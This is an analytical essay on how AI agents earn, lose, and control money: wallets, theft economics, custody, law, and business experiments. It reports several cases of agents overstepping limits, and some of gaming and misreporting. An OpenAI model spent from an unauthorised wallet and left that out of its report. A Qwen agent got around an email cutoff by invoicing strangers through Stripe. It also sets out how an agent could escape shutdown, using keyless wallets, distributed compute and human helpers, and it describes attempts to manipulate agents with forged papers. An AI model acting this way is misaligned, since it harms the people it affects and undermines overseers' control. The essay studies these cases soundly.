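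A few days later, a man on X asked for 4 SOL, about $310, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him its entire holding of its own memecoin, roughly 53 million tokens. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the tokens at $441,000, while ForkLog puts them at about $250,000. The price was moving quickly, so the two outlets may have checked it at different times.

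The man reportedly sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of the higher figure. If he sold into a single constant-product pool, he had about ten times as many tokens as the pool did, and the pool held only about $44,000 before the sale. The agent, which had received the tokens free, could hardly have got more by selling them quickly.

The story then made the coin more popular. According to SolanaFloor, trading fees and the new attention had raised the value of the agent's wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. The incident may have been profitable, and some traders suspected it was a publicity stunt.

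According to Pash, the agent's software crashed, and after the restart the agent no longer remembered that it already owned a large stock of the coin. It bought a small amount to give away, saw about 53 million tokens in the wallet and assumed they all came from the new purchase. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), another AI-written summary, says that the agent misinterpreted the request, but on Pash's account it understood the request well enough and misread its own balance.

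This is the same kind of memory lapse that made the café agent Mona order too many napkins, but its effect was much larger. Lobstar Wilde got one number wrong and gave away its entire stock of the coin, which it could not recover.

### The attacker's arithmetic

A thief who only wants money will attack an agent when the expected takings exceed the cost. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the wallet contains B dollars and the attempt costs c dollars, the attack is worth making when

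p × B > c

Suppose an attempt to rob an agent costs $500 in labour and fees and has a 1% chance of success. Any balance above $50,000 is then worth attacking. If the balance grows a thousandfold from there, to $50 million, and attempts still cost $500, the chance of success has to fall by the same factor, to below 0.001%, to make the attack unprofitable.

The table gives the break-even chance for some real balances, again at $500 per attempt.

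| Wallet | Balance | Attack pays if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, November 2025 | $3,393 | 15% |
| Truth Terminal, November 2025 | $17,485 | 2.9% |
| Freysa's first prize | $47,316 | 1.1% |
| Eliza, November 2025 | $138,957 | 0.36% |
| Eliza, at its peak | $23 million | 0.002% |
| A hypothetical rich agent | $50 million | 0.001% |

Freysa's game is a real example, because players paid for every attempt. The winning message cost $449.22, so it was worth sending if the player thought it had more than a 0.95% chance of winning. Only one of the game's 482 messages succeeded, or 0.2%. At those odds the message was worth about $98, so the winner must have been either better than the average player or lucky.

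B should be the amount the thief can sell the stolen assets for. At $500 per attempt and a 1% chance of success, Lobstar Wilde's memecoin holding looks worth stealing at its paper value of $441,000, but not at the $40,000 it would sell for. An agent that holds obscure memecoins therefore has some protection, but only because its wealth is hard for anyone to use, including the agent. If it converts its paper gains into bitcoin or dollars, it becomes more independent but also a much better target.

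Dividing money among many agents can make theft unprofitable. The Giza agents that Yu and colleagues counted held nearly $7 million in total but only about $230 each, so a thief who paid $500 to rob one of them would lose money even if the attack always worked. A limit on what an agent can spend without approval has a similar effect. But many copies of an agent run the same code on the same model, so an attack that works on one copy may work on all of them and let the thief take the full $7 million.

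Attackers can also try again, and may learn from each failure. Even if each attempt had only a 0.001% chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would have nearly a 10% chance of emptying the wallet. Most attempts would lose the attackers money, but that wouldn't reduce the owner's loss if one succeeded.

The possibility of total loss also affects how to read success stories. Suppose that each year an agent has an even chance of doubling its money or losing it all. The average gain is zero, but after ten years about one agent in a thousand still has its money, and if it started with $50,000 it now has $51.2 million. Someone who saw only that agent would take it as strong evidence that AI systems get rich.

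None of this is unique to AI. A company with $50 million is a more attractive target than a corner shop, and it protects itself by spending more on security. An agent with $50 million could do the same, for instance by hiring experts to look for weaknesses, so the arithmetic doesn't set a fixed ceiling on an agent's wealth. But an agent that kept $50,000 safe for a year has shown very little about whether it could keep $50 million safe.

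### Whether agents are getting harder to fool

Agents show some signs of improvement. The 25 or so Fortune journalists who tested Andon Labs' agent Vendo in 2026 also tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor then used Claude to write a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff and said the request was officially approved. Vendo rejected that too, Lichtenberg reported in June. About half a year earlier, forged documents had been enough to take over Claudius's shop.

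The comparison makes Vendo look somewhat better than it should. The letter seems to have been a request for forbidden goods, and AI companies train their models to refuse such requests no matter who makes them. The forged board papers called for generosity, which Claudius was already inclined to show. Vendo also faced fewer people. A fairer test would be to send Vendo a polite, plausible invoice for something legal.

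Vendo also refused when a member of Fortune's staff asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. If the staff member had no authority over the agent, refusing was good security, since a thief would also want the agent switched off. But an agent that refuses the same request from its real operator is dangerous. To be both secure and controllable, an agent must be able to identify who is giving an order, and forged papers are an attack on that ability.

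One refusal is also a very small sample. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about

3 / n

If all 482 messages to Freysa had failed, this would have shown only that each message's chance of success was below about 0.6%. To show that the chance is below 0.001%, the level that a $50 million wallet needs, testers would have to make about 300,000 attempts without a success. Those attempts would also have to be as good as those of real thieves, who would put far more effort into stealing $50 million than journalists put into getting a PlayStation. A few afternoons of testing by reporters can't establish this, but larger tests may be feasible because AI systems can write and send attacks cheaply.

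### Better models also help attackers

A thief can rent the same models as an honest operator. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test of how well AI agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, blockchain programs that often control money. In the test, GPT-5.3-Codex drained funds from vulnerable contracts 72% of the time, according to Harvey (2026), *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose*. Much stronger models have come out since.

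The 72% refers to contracts with an exploitable flaw, so it isn't the chance of robbing a wallet picked at random. It also concerns faulty code and is weak evidence of how easily someone can talk an agent into a payment. An agent that keeps its money in smart contracts is exposed to both dangers.

Better models change both the cost of an attack and its chance of success. Suppose a new model makes an agent a hundred times harder to fool, so that the chance of success drops from 1% to 0.01%. If attackers use the same model to cut the cost of an attempt from $500 to $5, they still break even when the agent holds $50,000, so the agent can't safely hold more money than before.

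Defenders have some advantages. They can run the attacking model against their own system before they put any money in it, and fix what it finds. They can also use several unrelated checks, so that a message that gets past one isn't enough. But an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw and can search thousands of wallets for it at once. Careful operators with strong models will probably gain from this race, while the typical agent project, which nobody maintains properly, will probably lose. That would make small, neglected treasuries less safe over time, even if the best agents become very hard to rob.

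### When the agent is the thief

Agents have also taken funds themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had spent from a crypto wallet it had no permission to use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model was updating a trading app on 26 June and had to get it running on a test version of Ethereum, which required a small fee in test tokens. The model had none and failed to get any for free, so it found somebody else's wallet that it could use and paid the fee from there.

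Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the tokens had no market value. The model's logs show that it considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet and concluded that doing so was acceptable, partly because the tokens were worthless. It then left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace the account holder's permission with its own judgment about harm. The company has since added protections against such models going online during similar tests.

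Free Press Journal repeats the claim that the same behaviour on the main Ethereum network would have taken real money. That is true, but the model might have behaved differently there, since it gave the tokens' lack of value as a reason for its actions. The case is better evidence that an agent will bend rules to finish a task than that it will steal to get rich.

OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, three months after it happened, while auditing old runs. An agent that had stolen real money could have moved it almost anywhere in that time. The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them in about fifteen minutes.

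Illicit income changes the extrapolation considerably because most of the limits on honest earnings don't apply to it. A thief needs no customers, fans or trading skill, and competition doesn't push down the price of stolen bitcoin. A thief can also take at once a sum that an honest agent would need decades to earn. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which shows how much a capable group of people could take. Yudkowsky and Soares make theft the first source of money for their fictional AI, Sable, and the modest sums that Claudius and the agent in Poland took in are not evidence against that part of the story.

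Stolen money is harder to use, however. The blockchain shows where it went, exchanges may refuse it, and the victims and the police will look for it. An agent with a law-abiding operator would probably lose the money as soon as the operator found out. An agent that had escaped its operator would avoid that risk, but it would need people or companies to accept its payments without asking where the money came from.

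An AI agent that stole money would also have to protect it from other thieves. The same arithmetic applies to stolen and earned money, except that the agent couldn't go to the police if its stolen money were taken.

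## Who holds the keys, the account and the legal title

An agent's operator can usually empty its wallet, cancel its card or switch the agent off, and nearly always legally owns the money too. If an agent earned $10 million under such an arrangement, its operator would get rich.

### Three layers of custody

Custody, or control over money, has technical, institutional and legal layers. A shop assistant with a key to the till has technical custody of the cash, because the assistant can take it out. The company has institutional custody of the shop's bank account, because the account is in the company's name and the bank follows the company's instructions. The company also has legal custody, because it owns the takings and owes the unpaid bills.

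An ordinary crypto wallet involves no institution, and creating one requires no proof of identity. Arkham argued in October 2024 that this could let software hold capital without the identity checks that keep it out of banks.

| Case | Who can make a payment | Whose name is on the account | Who owns the money and owes the debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | nobody's, for a crypto wallet | probably Ayrey, until a non-profit takes over |
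| Andon Market | Luna, with a corporate card, and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| A typical agent wallet | the agent, within limits, and its operator | the operator's, if an exchange provides the wallet; otherwise nobody's | the operator |

### Truth Terminal's wallet

In October 2024, while traders were fighting over GOAT, Ayrey said on X that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the bot's needs, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He said he would leave the wallet's tokens alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions.

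Ayrey also had 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth $490,000 according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. He said he hadn't traded any of it because he knew so much about how the bot worked that trading would be unfair. He still had a serious conflict of interest, because he approved the bot's posts and they could move the price of a coin he owned. A human client whose money manager was in that position could demand an account of every trade and go to court, whereas Truth Terminal had only Ayrey's promise.

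The bot could not legally own the coins people sent to the wallet, so they presumably became Ayrey's, even if the donors thought they were giving them to the bot. Ayrey may have had some obligation to use the coins as the donors intended.

CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* reports that on 23 October Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, asked the bot whether it would like its own wallet. Having one would have changed little while Ayrey ran the bot's software, because someone who controls the computer an agent runs on can normally read any key stored there or tell the agent what to sign.

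The foundation Ayrey set up in January 2025 was meant to manage the bot's money and intellectual property. ChainCatcher describes it as a short-term solution on the way to making the bot autonomous. In October 2025 the BBC wrote that an organisation called the Truth Collective "will be" a non-profit that owns the wallets until AIs may own property themselves, so the transfer may have been unfinished nine months later. Even after a transfer, the non-profit would own the wallets, and the people who run it could overrule the bot.

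The layers can also fail separately. On 29 October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a memecoin. He told the BBC that they had sent fake documents to the company that managed his web domain, and that he needed three days to get the account back. The crypto wallets were safe because no company could hand over the keys by mistake.

### The contracts behind Andon Market

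Andon Market's website called the shop San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and quoted "Luna, Owner". But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease before handing the shop to Luna, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Fortune reports that Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so they still get their wages if Luna spends everything.

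The rent comes to $270,000 over the three years, nearly three times Luna's starting budget, and Andon Labs owes the difference. A landlord wants a tenant it can sue, so it would be very unlikely to accept a promise from Luna, which legally owns nothing and can't appear in court.

Legal standing affects how much capital an agent needs. A human shopkeeper can sign a lease and pay the rent out of future sales. An agent with money but no legal standing might have to pay much of the $270,000 in advance, or find a person or company to sign for it. Suppliers and lenders have the same reason to refuse it credit.

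### How an agent wallet works

Giving an agent a wallet's private key means trusting it with everything in the wallet. Wallets designed for agents can avoid this by giving the agent only limited powers, though the details vary.

1. The owner creates a wallet and keeps the master key.
2. The owner gives the agent a weaker key with rules attached. It might allow payments of up to $100 a day to five named suppliers for one month.
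3. The agent uses this key to request a payment.
4. The wallet's software checks the request against the rules, then pays or refuses.
5. The owner can cancel the agent's key at any time, and whatever is left stays in the wallet.

Ordinary software enforces the rules, so they hold even when somebody has tricked the model. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) describes the wallet as where a model's guess about what to do becomes a binding instruction. Asking a person to confirm every payment is safer, but it becomes a bottleneck as agents do more on their own.

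A daily spending limit mainly gives the owner time to notice a problem. At $100 a day an agent can still spend $36,500 in a year, so the owner has to look at the records now and then. A wallet can also have a circuit breaker, which suspends the agent's access if its spending suddenly becomes much faster than usual.

If the operator and the agent share a single master key, the operator can't cut off the agent's access by cancelling a weaker key. Either of them can send everything to a new wallet that the other can't open, so whoever does this first gets the money. The operator's main advantage is that it can switch off the agent's computer, but this helps only if the operator notices in time.

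### Authority over someone else's money

Companies launched several payment products for agents in 2026. Most let an agent spend a user's money rather than money of its own.

Coinbase for Agents, released in June, connects assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to a user's existing Coinbase account. The user sets a spending limit and chooses whether the agent draws on the main balance or a separate portfolio (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). An agent confined to the separate portfolio can't see the user's other holdings. The user can ask for a single recommendation, order one trade a day for a week, or give the agent an investment idea and let it carry out a strategy. The agent can also buy data and computing power through x402. Coinbase calls this financial autonomy, but any profits go into the user's account.

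ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, gives agents less freedom. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes a purchase:

1. The agent finds something to buy.
2. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.
3. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.
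4. The charge goes to the user's card.

With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent never holds a balance. Only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use the wallet at first. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents buy things within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). That would remove the fingerprint scan, but the user would still pay.

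The same week, Base added wallets that let agents receive, send and spend money, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (2026). An agent must be able to receive money to accumulate any, but that ability was not new. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes AgentKit, Coinbase's free software from 2024 for giving agents wallets. Whether an agent on Base controls its money depends on who else has the keys, which EconoTimes doesn't report.

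| Product | Who approves each payment | Can the agent build up a balance? | Whose money is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | nobody, within the user's limits | yes, in the user's account | the user's |
| Wallet access on Base | depends on the set-up | yes | in practice, whoever has the keys; in law, probably the operator's |
| ChatGPT Wallet | the user | no | the user's |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the multi-university research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), distinguishes between two meanings of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning, and "execution autonomy" if outsiders can't tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet adds neither, since it doesn't make the model more intelligent and the operator can still turn off the server. Companies that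 sell agent wallets often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, which the survey lists among the field's common misconceptions.

A wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for a person, but ordinary bank software can do that too. Industry partners fund IC3, and one of the survey's two editors is also chief scientist at a blockchain company, so neither IC3 nor that editor has an obvious reason to play down what crypto wallets can do.

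### What the law allows

AI agents are not legal persons. They can't own property or make a contract in their own name, and nobody can sue them. Governments could change this, since they already treat companies as legal persons, but some American legislators want to rule it out. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies to recognise an AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed that no AI system could own property and that any assets connected with one would belong to the people or organisations responsible for it.

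Banks add a practical barrier, because they have to check who their customers are. Agents can probably get furthest with Meow, a financial company for businesses. Valliani (2026) reports in *How Meow Built Agentic Banking and Agent Payment Rails, with Brandon Arvanaghi* that an agent can use Meow's service to set up a company and apply for a bank account with a single prompt. The agent fills in the forms, but the account is in the name of a person or company, and the application still has to pass the usual compliance checks. Arvanaghi, Meow's chief executive, would probably sell more accounts if agents could hold them in their own name, but he says they can't unless Congress acts.

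A company can therefore own the money and sign the contracts while an agent makes the decisions. But a company normally has owners and directors, who can overrule or dismiss the agent. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could get around this in parts of the United States by forming a limited liability company, writing rules that make it follow a program's decisions, and then leaving it with no human members. This is a reading of company law rather than an established practice, and a legislature could amend the law to prevent it.

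A trust could also hold an agent's money. The trustee owns the money but must use it for a stated purpose. Many US states already allow trusts for the care of a pet, with a person appointed to make sure the trustee spends the money on the pet. A similar trust might work for an AI if a court accepted its purpose. It would protect the money from a greedy operator, but the agent, like the pet, would not own or control it.

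The law is clearer about who is responsible for an agent's actions, at least when its operator is known. Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. He considers the question unresolved when an anonymous developer deploys the agent on computers scattered around the world.

American financial regulation has a gap in the same place. Allen and colleagues explain that guidance from 2013 distinguishes people who use cryptocurrency from businesses that exchange it, and puts most of the obligations on the businesses. Checks therefore happen mainly when someone exchanges crypto for ordinary money, and an agent that earns and spends only crypto from its own wallet might never be checked. It could rent a server with crypto, but it would struggle to pay a San Francisco landlord.

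### Companies that shut agents out

A shop may refuse to serve an agent even if the agent has a legitimate user and a working card. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can shop online and book travel. Amazon blocked it two weeks later, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026). Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it about the integration and that Muse didn't identify itself as an AI while browsing. Meta replied that Muse had no access to passwords or payment methods and that users approved every transaction.

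Both companies could be right. The approval happens inside Muse, so Amazon can't tell whether anyone gave it. If a customer later denies ordering a television, Amazon has to deal with the dispute. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep a rival's assistant from coming between it and its customers, and it is hard to say which reason mattered more.

JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from customers' accounts because it can't verify who they represent and could be liable for their mistakes. Similar bans would limit even a shop manager like Luna, which bought much of its stock on Amazon. If Amazon shut it out, it would need a person to place those orders or would have to find other suppliers.

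Some companies are working to make it easier for agents to use websites and buy things. OpenAI released guidance alongside ChatGPT Wallet to help businesses accept purchases by agents. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) notes that websites have to avoid blocking agents by accident and that fraud systems have to recognise agents' legitimate purchases. Daodu also describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof. It lets a website demand evidence of who an agent is acting for, tied to a government identity document and a biometric signature.

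If x401 is widely adopted, doing business will become easier for agents with a known person behind them and harder for other agents. A shop that can ask every agent for a person's name has little reason to serve an agent that can't provide one.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

Allen and colleagues also consider an agent that escapes most of these controls, which they call an unstoppable autonomous agent. Someone might release one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might break out of its restrictions and copy itself. It would need roughly the following:

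- a wallet whose key no person has
- a model it can run without an AI company's permission, such as one that anyone can download
- rented computers in several places, so that no single owner could shut it down
- enough income to keep paying for them

The owner of each computer could still unplug it, but that would achieve little if copies were running elsewhere, and the agent could pay for a replacement. Others could not cancel the agent's key, because they would have no master key. The survey raises the concern that no single party would have the authority or ability to intervene. It also notes that agents with all sorts of goals may find it useful to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so even an agent released for a harmless purpose might do so.

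Experiments cited in the survey suggest that models could do parts of this. Some models have created a live copy of themselves on the machine they were running on. Others could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they couldn't complete a move to outside computers and had particular trouble with identity checks. Stronger models have since come out, so these experiments are weak evidence that current ones would fail. Identity checks may remain an obstacle longer than the other difficulties, though, because they require a person rather than skill.

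The supply of suitable hardware is smaller than it looks. Networks such as io.net let people rent out their computers for AI work and take payment in crypto. io.net lists 327,000 devices, but Wu reports that only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. A few thousand machines would be plenty for one agent with a modest model, but they would be scarce if thousands of agents needed them.

Even if an agent holds the key to its stablecoins, the companies that issue them could freeze them, just as they can freeze a thief's. They already freeze tokens to enforce sanctions. Nobody can freeze bitcoin this way, but its price moves too much for it to be convenient for paying bills.

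Wu cites an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models open-ended decisions about money in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79% of the time. The institute promotes bitcoin, and the models may have repeated what people write about it online. Still, an agent that saved in bitcoin would hold its savings in the form that is hardest to take away.

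Most agents are much less independent than this. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase and several other trading platforms within minutes, while the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains kept working. An agent with its own key could have kept making payments during the outage if it wasn't running on Amazon's computers.

### Whether capability lowers the barrier

Agents gained much better access to money between 2024 and 2026, while models were improving rapidly. Coinbase, for example, went from offering a toolkit for programmers to letting any customer connect an assistant to an account. Better models contribute to this because companies offer such products when they expect agents to be useful enough that people will want them to pay for things. Competition between payment companies will probably widen access further, but that doesn't necessarily make it less important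 who holds the keys, the account and the legal title.

But the companies could have refused, as JPMorgan did. A bank doesn't have to accept an agent as a customer, however intelligent it is, and in some ways a more capable agent gives the bank more to worry about. The new access is also mostly revocable permission to spend a user's money. Ten years of steady progress could produce agents that handle billions of dollars without owning anything.

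An agent could try to deceive the institutions instead. The hackers who took over Ayrey's X account deceived a web domain company with fake documents, and a capable agent could presumably produce better ones. But banks check more carefully than web domain companies do, and an agent can lose an account opened under a false identity as soon as the bank finds out.

Working through willing people is a more promising route. An agent can't open a bank account or sign a lease, but a person can do both and then follow the agent's instructions. The agent could recruit someone by paying well or being likeable, and more capable agents should be better at both. The bank wouldn't need to know the agent existed.

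The weakness of this plan is that the helper legally owns the money and may run off with it. Suppose an agent pays a helper $2,000 a month, and the helper expects the job to last two years. Running off would cost the helper $48,000 in lost wages, so a completely selfish helper will stay honest only while holding less than that. To keep $50 million safe, the agent would need more than 1,000 helpers and would pay them about $25 million a year in total.

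Real people are often more honest than this, and an agent that judges character well could choose its helpers carefully. It could also keep the money in a crypto wallet that requires signatures from two of three helpers, so that no single helper could take it. Criminals hide large sums under other people's names, even though they can't sue those people either. The barrier is probably lower for an agent that can recruit and supervise people well, but the agent would depend on its helpers much as it once depended on its operator.

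Ayrey is about as willing to help an agent as anyone could be. He wants Truth Terminal to "own itself", hired a team for the project and was in charge of a portfolio quoted at about $50 million. In October 2025, he was still choosing which of Truth Terminal's posts to publish, because he thought letting it run entirely by itself would be irresponsible.

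## How the limits combine as AI systems improve

An agent can lack customers, make expensive mistakes, lose money to thieves or have its profits kept by its operator. A better model would fix some of these problems and barely affect others. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates how they interact.

### The limits in one formula

Money the agent can direct = h × [D × s × r × (1 − a) − c]

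- D is the amount people are willing to spend with agents each month.
- s is the share of that spending that this agent wins.
- r is the fraction of its orders that it delivers without a costly error.
- a is the fraction of its takings that it loses to thieves and swindlers.
- c is its running costs.
- h is the fraction of the profit that the agent controls.

Suppose people spend $100,000 a month with agents, and one agent wins 1% of that, or $1,000 of orders. It delivers half of them properly and collects $500. It loses a fifth of this to swindlers and spends $300 on running costs, leaving a profit of $100. If the operator lets the agent control a tenth of the profit, the agent directs $10.

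| Change from the example | Monthly profit | Money the agent directs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $10 |
| No losses to swindlers (a = 0) | $200 | $20 |
| No running costs (c = 0) | $400 | $40 |
| Perfect reliability (r = 1) | $500 | $50 |
| Full control (h = 1) | $100 | $100 |
| All four of these improvements | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten times the share (s = 10%) | $3,700 | $370 |
| A hundred times the spending (D = $10 million) | $39,700 | $3,970 |
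| No control (h = 0) | $100 | $0 |

Perfect reliability multiplies the profit by five, but reliability can't improve after that. Even a flawless agent with no costs and full control would direct only $1,000 a month, because it can't collect more than its customers order. Growth beyond that has to come from D or s. Since s can't exceed 100%, an agent that won the entire market would still take in only $100,000 a month unless D grew too.

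The rows for a larger share and a larger market optimistically assume that costs stay at $300 while the agent handles ten or a hundred times as many orders. If costs grew in proportion, a hundredfold rise in D would raise the profit to $10,000 instead of $39,700.

The formula also treats the factors as independent, but they affect each other. A reliable agent keeps its customers, so a higher r should eventually raise s. A rich agent attracts more thieves, which may raise a, and a thief can take years of savings as well as this month's earnings. The formula doesn't describe an agent that steals, since it needs no customers. The formula also doesn't hold when the agent loses money, because the operator usually pays the whole loss.

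### Why early results can mislead

In the example, the agent breaks even when it delivers 37.5% of its orders properly. At 35% it loses $20 a month, at 40% it makes $20, and at 50% it makes $100. If reliability rose from 10% to 35%, someone who saw only the monthly balance would see a loss every time and could conclude that agents can't make money. The sceptics could be making this mistake about the early earnings.

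Some real agents may be fairly close to such a threshold. In its million-dollar contest, Andon Labs had three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and run them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742 in total. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales. Every sale came through Google Ads, but only 1.7% of clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

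An ordinary improvement in selling would remove most of the loss from Fable's five businesses. They took in $698 and lost about $1,015, so they must have spent about $1,713. If 4% of the same clicks had led to sales, the businesses would have taken in about $1,640, and their average loss would have fallen from $203 to about $14. This estimate ignores the cost of filling the extra orders and of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish. Fable's true conversion rate is also uncertain, since with only eleven sales it could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%.

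GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by selling nothing. It concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, which was true over three days. It spent $65 per business on advertising and lost only $89 on average. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs thought the decision owed more to pessimism than to data. An agent that stops selling whenever it expects a loss can't learn how close it was to making a profit.

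The opposite mistake is to see profit rise from $100 to $500 and expect it to reach $2,500 next. In the example, no further gain in reliability could raise profit that much. Claudius's shop probably made a similar jump when better models and tools largely ended its losing weeks. That gain can't be repeated, and the shop's customers will still come from the same few offices.

Large growth also does little to make an agent independent while h is zero. Truth Terminal's portfolio grew about a thousandfold on paper, but Ayrey had the final say over it, and another thousandfold rise would not have changed that.

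### One weak step can spoil the product

Economists have a standard model for work in which every step matters. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, rubber seals called O-rings, failed in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the disaster to explain why small differences in skill can produce large differences in output. In his model, a product goes through n tasks, and each task has a quality q, the fraction of the product's value that survives it. The expected value is

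(value if everything goes perfectly) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks at 95% each, the product keeps about 60% of its value. If one of the ten drops to 10%, the product keeps about 6%, and it would keep only 10% even if the other nine were perfect.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are already done well. Likewise, making the invented agent perfectly reliable adds $40 to the money it directs if it controls a tenth of the profit, and $400 if it controls all of it. People who fix one limit at a time may therefore see disappointing results until they fix the last one.

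In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, a company called Bottleneck Labs handed an agent named Saul a working iPhone app, some money and an unlocked computer, and told it to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours. Saul made several useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, so better programming would hardly have helped. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing new.

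### When an agent can get around a weak step

Sometimes an agent can try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working and a failure does no harm, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. Kremer rules out making up for low quality with quantity within a single product, since two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. But the economist Garett Jones extends the theory with "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Signing a three-year lease is an O-ring job, but looking for a supplier is close to foolproof, because an agent can write to fifty and needs only one good reply.

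An agent can also catch a mistake before it spoils anything expensive. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if he found their work acceptable. In this version of the model, the best workers belong at the end, because a mistake there ruins all the earlier work. For an agent with only an hour of human help a day, this suggests using the hour on finished work just before it goes to a customer.

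*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only at the end can also make it worthwhile to give an AI a step that a person would do better. Suppose a job has three steps, and each check by a person costs $10.

1. The AI gets the first and last steps right 95% of the time. A person can do the middle one for $8.
2. If the person does the middle step, someone has to check the AI's work twice. With repeats after failures, the job costs about $29.
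3. If the AI does all three steps, someone checks only the final result. When the AI gets the middle step right 85% of the time, the job costs about $13, again with repeats.

On its own, the middle step would cost nearly $12 to give to the AI, since someone would have to check it, so a person is cheaper. In the chain, the AI is much cheaper. (These figures ignore the AI's own fees.)

The switch is also sudden. While the AI gets the middle step right less than about 38% of the time, improving it doesn't lower the cost, because the firm uses a person anyway. Above 38%, the person's job disappears and costs start to fall. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for such chains in real work, where AI does more of a given step if it also does the neighbouring ones. They studied companies that use AI and still have a person check the result, so their findings show how agents could take over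 more of the work, but not that agents would keep the proceeds.

Some workarounds get an agent past one limit but leave a more important one in place. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to audit people's code. After its email services cut it off for sending too much, it used the payment company Stripe, which delivers invoices by email, to send strangers 50 invoices worth $12,350 for work they had not ordered. This got its emails through, but its main problem was that nobody wanted to buy. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing, at a cost of about $2,800 in model fees.

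As a last resort, an agent can pay a person to do a step it can't do itself, but the price may rise as the agent gets better at everything else. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find in *O-Ring Automation* that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. For example, a person's signature on a lease is worth much more to an agent once it can run a shop. Unless many people are willing to sign, the signer can ask for much of the profit.

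Economists disagree about how much such weak links hold back whole economies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) recounts the growth economist Charles Jones's argument that they can prevent the acceleration one might expect from AI. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Such automation is more likely to help an agent whose weak step is stocktaking than one that needs a landlord's trust, which automation cannot supply.

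### What would move each limit

The limits respond to different things, so a general improvement in AI would not raise them all together.

| Limit | In the formula | What mainly moves it | If every agent gets a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly mistakes | r | capability | fewer, until r reaches 100% |
| Model fees | c | cost | lower for the same work |
| Rent and stock | c | cost, mostly outside AI | little change |
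| Spending open to agents | D | adoption by firms, and law | probably grows, after a delay |
| Winning customers or donors | s | rivals' progress | no change on average |
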